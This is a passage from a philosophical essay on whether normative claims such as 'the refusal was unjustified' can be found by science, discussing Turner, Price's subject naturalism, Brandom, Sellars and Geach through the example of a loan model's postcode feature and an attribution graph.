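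The normativist's answer therefore seems to succeed against a fully general version of Turner's view, but it defends only norms of reasoning. Turner could admit that there are good and bad reasons for belief and still treat the claim that lenders shouldn't consider postcodes as our equivalent of a taboo. A normativist can reply that if Turner accepts some normative facts, he can't object to others merely because they would be normative. This reply removes one objection to the claim about postcodes but doesn't show that the claim is true.

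On Turner's view, an attribution graph can't justify the refusal because nothing could justify it in the normativists' sense. The graph and a study of the bank's staff could together explain the refusal and the protests against it. The applicant might learn from them why people in her position tend to complain about postcode penalties, but she would still have to decide whether to complain.

### Talk that doesn't describe

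Gaitán-Torres has a different objection to Turner. We call the islanders' belief false because we take them to be attributing to the lagoon a property it doesn't have. Turner seems to assume that all normative claims do something similar, but perhaps they don't. When a borrower says "I promise to repay you", she isn't reporting a promise that already existed, and nobody thinks physicists have overlooked it. If "Martin shouldn't have refused her" isn't a report either, science can leave it out without missing anything.

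The philosopher Huw Price has developed this idea into a general kind of naturalism. Many philosophers look to science to learn what exists, and then struggle to find a place for values, meanings and numbers among cells and particles. Knowles explains in *Anti-Representationalism, Naturalism, and Placement Metaphysics* that for Price these "placement problems" depend on representationalism, roughly the assumption that the function of language is to represent the world. If we give up that assumption, we needn't ask what "justified" stands for, and can ask instead what people do with the word and why creatures like us came to have it. Price calls this approach "subject naturalism" because it starts from the scientific account of the people who speak, and he contrasts it with "object naturalism", which starts from the scientific account of what exists.

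Price also argues that object naturalists can't finish their project. To find a place for goodness, they ask what "good" stands for. But physics doesn't mention the relation of standing for something either, so they have to find a place for that too. They would have to ask what "stands for" stands for, and so rely on the relation they are trying to place. Price (2014), in *Representationalism Revisited*, defends this argument against Diego Lawler and Eleonora Orlando. The circularity is awkward for object naturalists but may not defeat their project, since linguists also have to use language to study language.

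Price extends his view from normative talk to all talk, which might seem to remove the contrast between describing and doing something else. He answers by distinguishing two senses of "represent". A state may represent something by varying with it, as the needle of a fuel gauge varies with the fuel in the tank. A claim may represent by having a place in reasoning, so that other claims follow from it or conflict with it. The loan model's postcode feature represents in the first sense. "The refusal was unjustified" represents only in the second, so it is no surprise that researchers find nothing in the network or the bank that varies with it.

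Brandom (2006) reads Sellars along similar lines. In his course notes *Two Cultures, Two Philosophical Tasks, Two Tables*, he takes Sellars to place normative words outside "the dimension of describing and explaining", where science is the measure. Even within that dimension, Sellars thinks some words do something other than describe. "Copper must melt at 1,085°C" doesn't mention any feature of copper beyond its melting at that temperature. The word "must" makes explicit that we may infer the melting from the copper and the heat. Brandom classes Price's view as "pragmatic naturalism", and remarks that scientific naturalists often don't count it, or McDowell's, as naturalism at all.

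The British philosopher Peter Geach pressed a well-known objection to the idea that normative words have some other job. Someone who says "The refusal was unjustified" may be challenging the bank to defend or withdraw it, but someone who says "If the refusal was unjustified, the bank owes her an apology" isn't challenging anybody. The words must mean the same in both sentences, because together the sentences imply that the bank owes her an apology. So their meaning can't consist in making a challenge.

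Price can meet the difficulty with Brandom's account of meaning, which he has already borrowed. On that account, the meaning of "The refusal was unjustified" depends on what follows from it and what would entitle someone to say it, and this doesn't change when we put "if" in front. But Brandom explains these relations in terms of commitments and entitlements, which he refuses to reduce to anything else, so Price disagrees less with normativists the more he relies on Brandom.

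Price hardly disagrees with them about circuits. Sellars wrote that when we call a state knowledge we aren't describing it empirically, and Price could say the same of calling a refusal justified. Koons (2022), in *Sellars on Compatibilism and the Consequence Argument*, illustrates the difference with a contradiction. It is absurd for a person to assert something and also deny it, but from a purely empirical standpoint there can be nothing absurd about two sets of neurons firing at the same time. Similarly, a feature labelled "always paid on time" might be active in the loan model together with one labelled "missed payments". A graph would record two contributions to the score. We find a fault only if we treat the labels as claims that one person can't properly make together.

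Price disagrees with normativists who infer that there must be a separate realm of normative facts that science can't reach. Sellars and Brandom don't infer this, and McDowell says that reasons needn't be spooky. McDowell may still think that Price concedes too much to science, since McDowell sees no reason to deny that saying what someone knows describes that person.

On Price's naturalism, therefore, an attribution graph can't justify the loan refusal, but this is no defect in the graph. The graph describes what happened in the network. Somebody at the bank has to justify the refusal, which is something else people do with words.

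This leaves the applicant wondering what it would be for her to be right and the bank wrong. Price can let her say "It is true that the refusal was unjustified", since on his view, as on Brandom's, "it is true that" doesn't attribute a further property to the claim. But the bank can also say that it is true that the refusal was justified. A subject naturalist can explain what each is doing with the word "justified" and why people have such a word. If she wants to know which of them is right, she has to consider the missed payments and the postcode herself.
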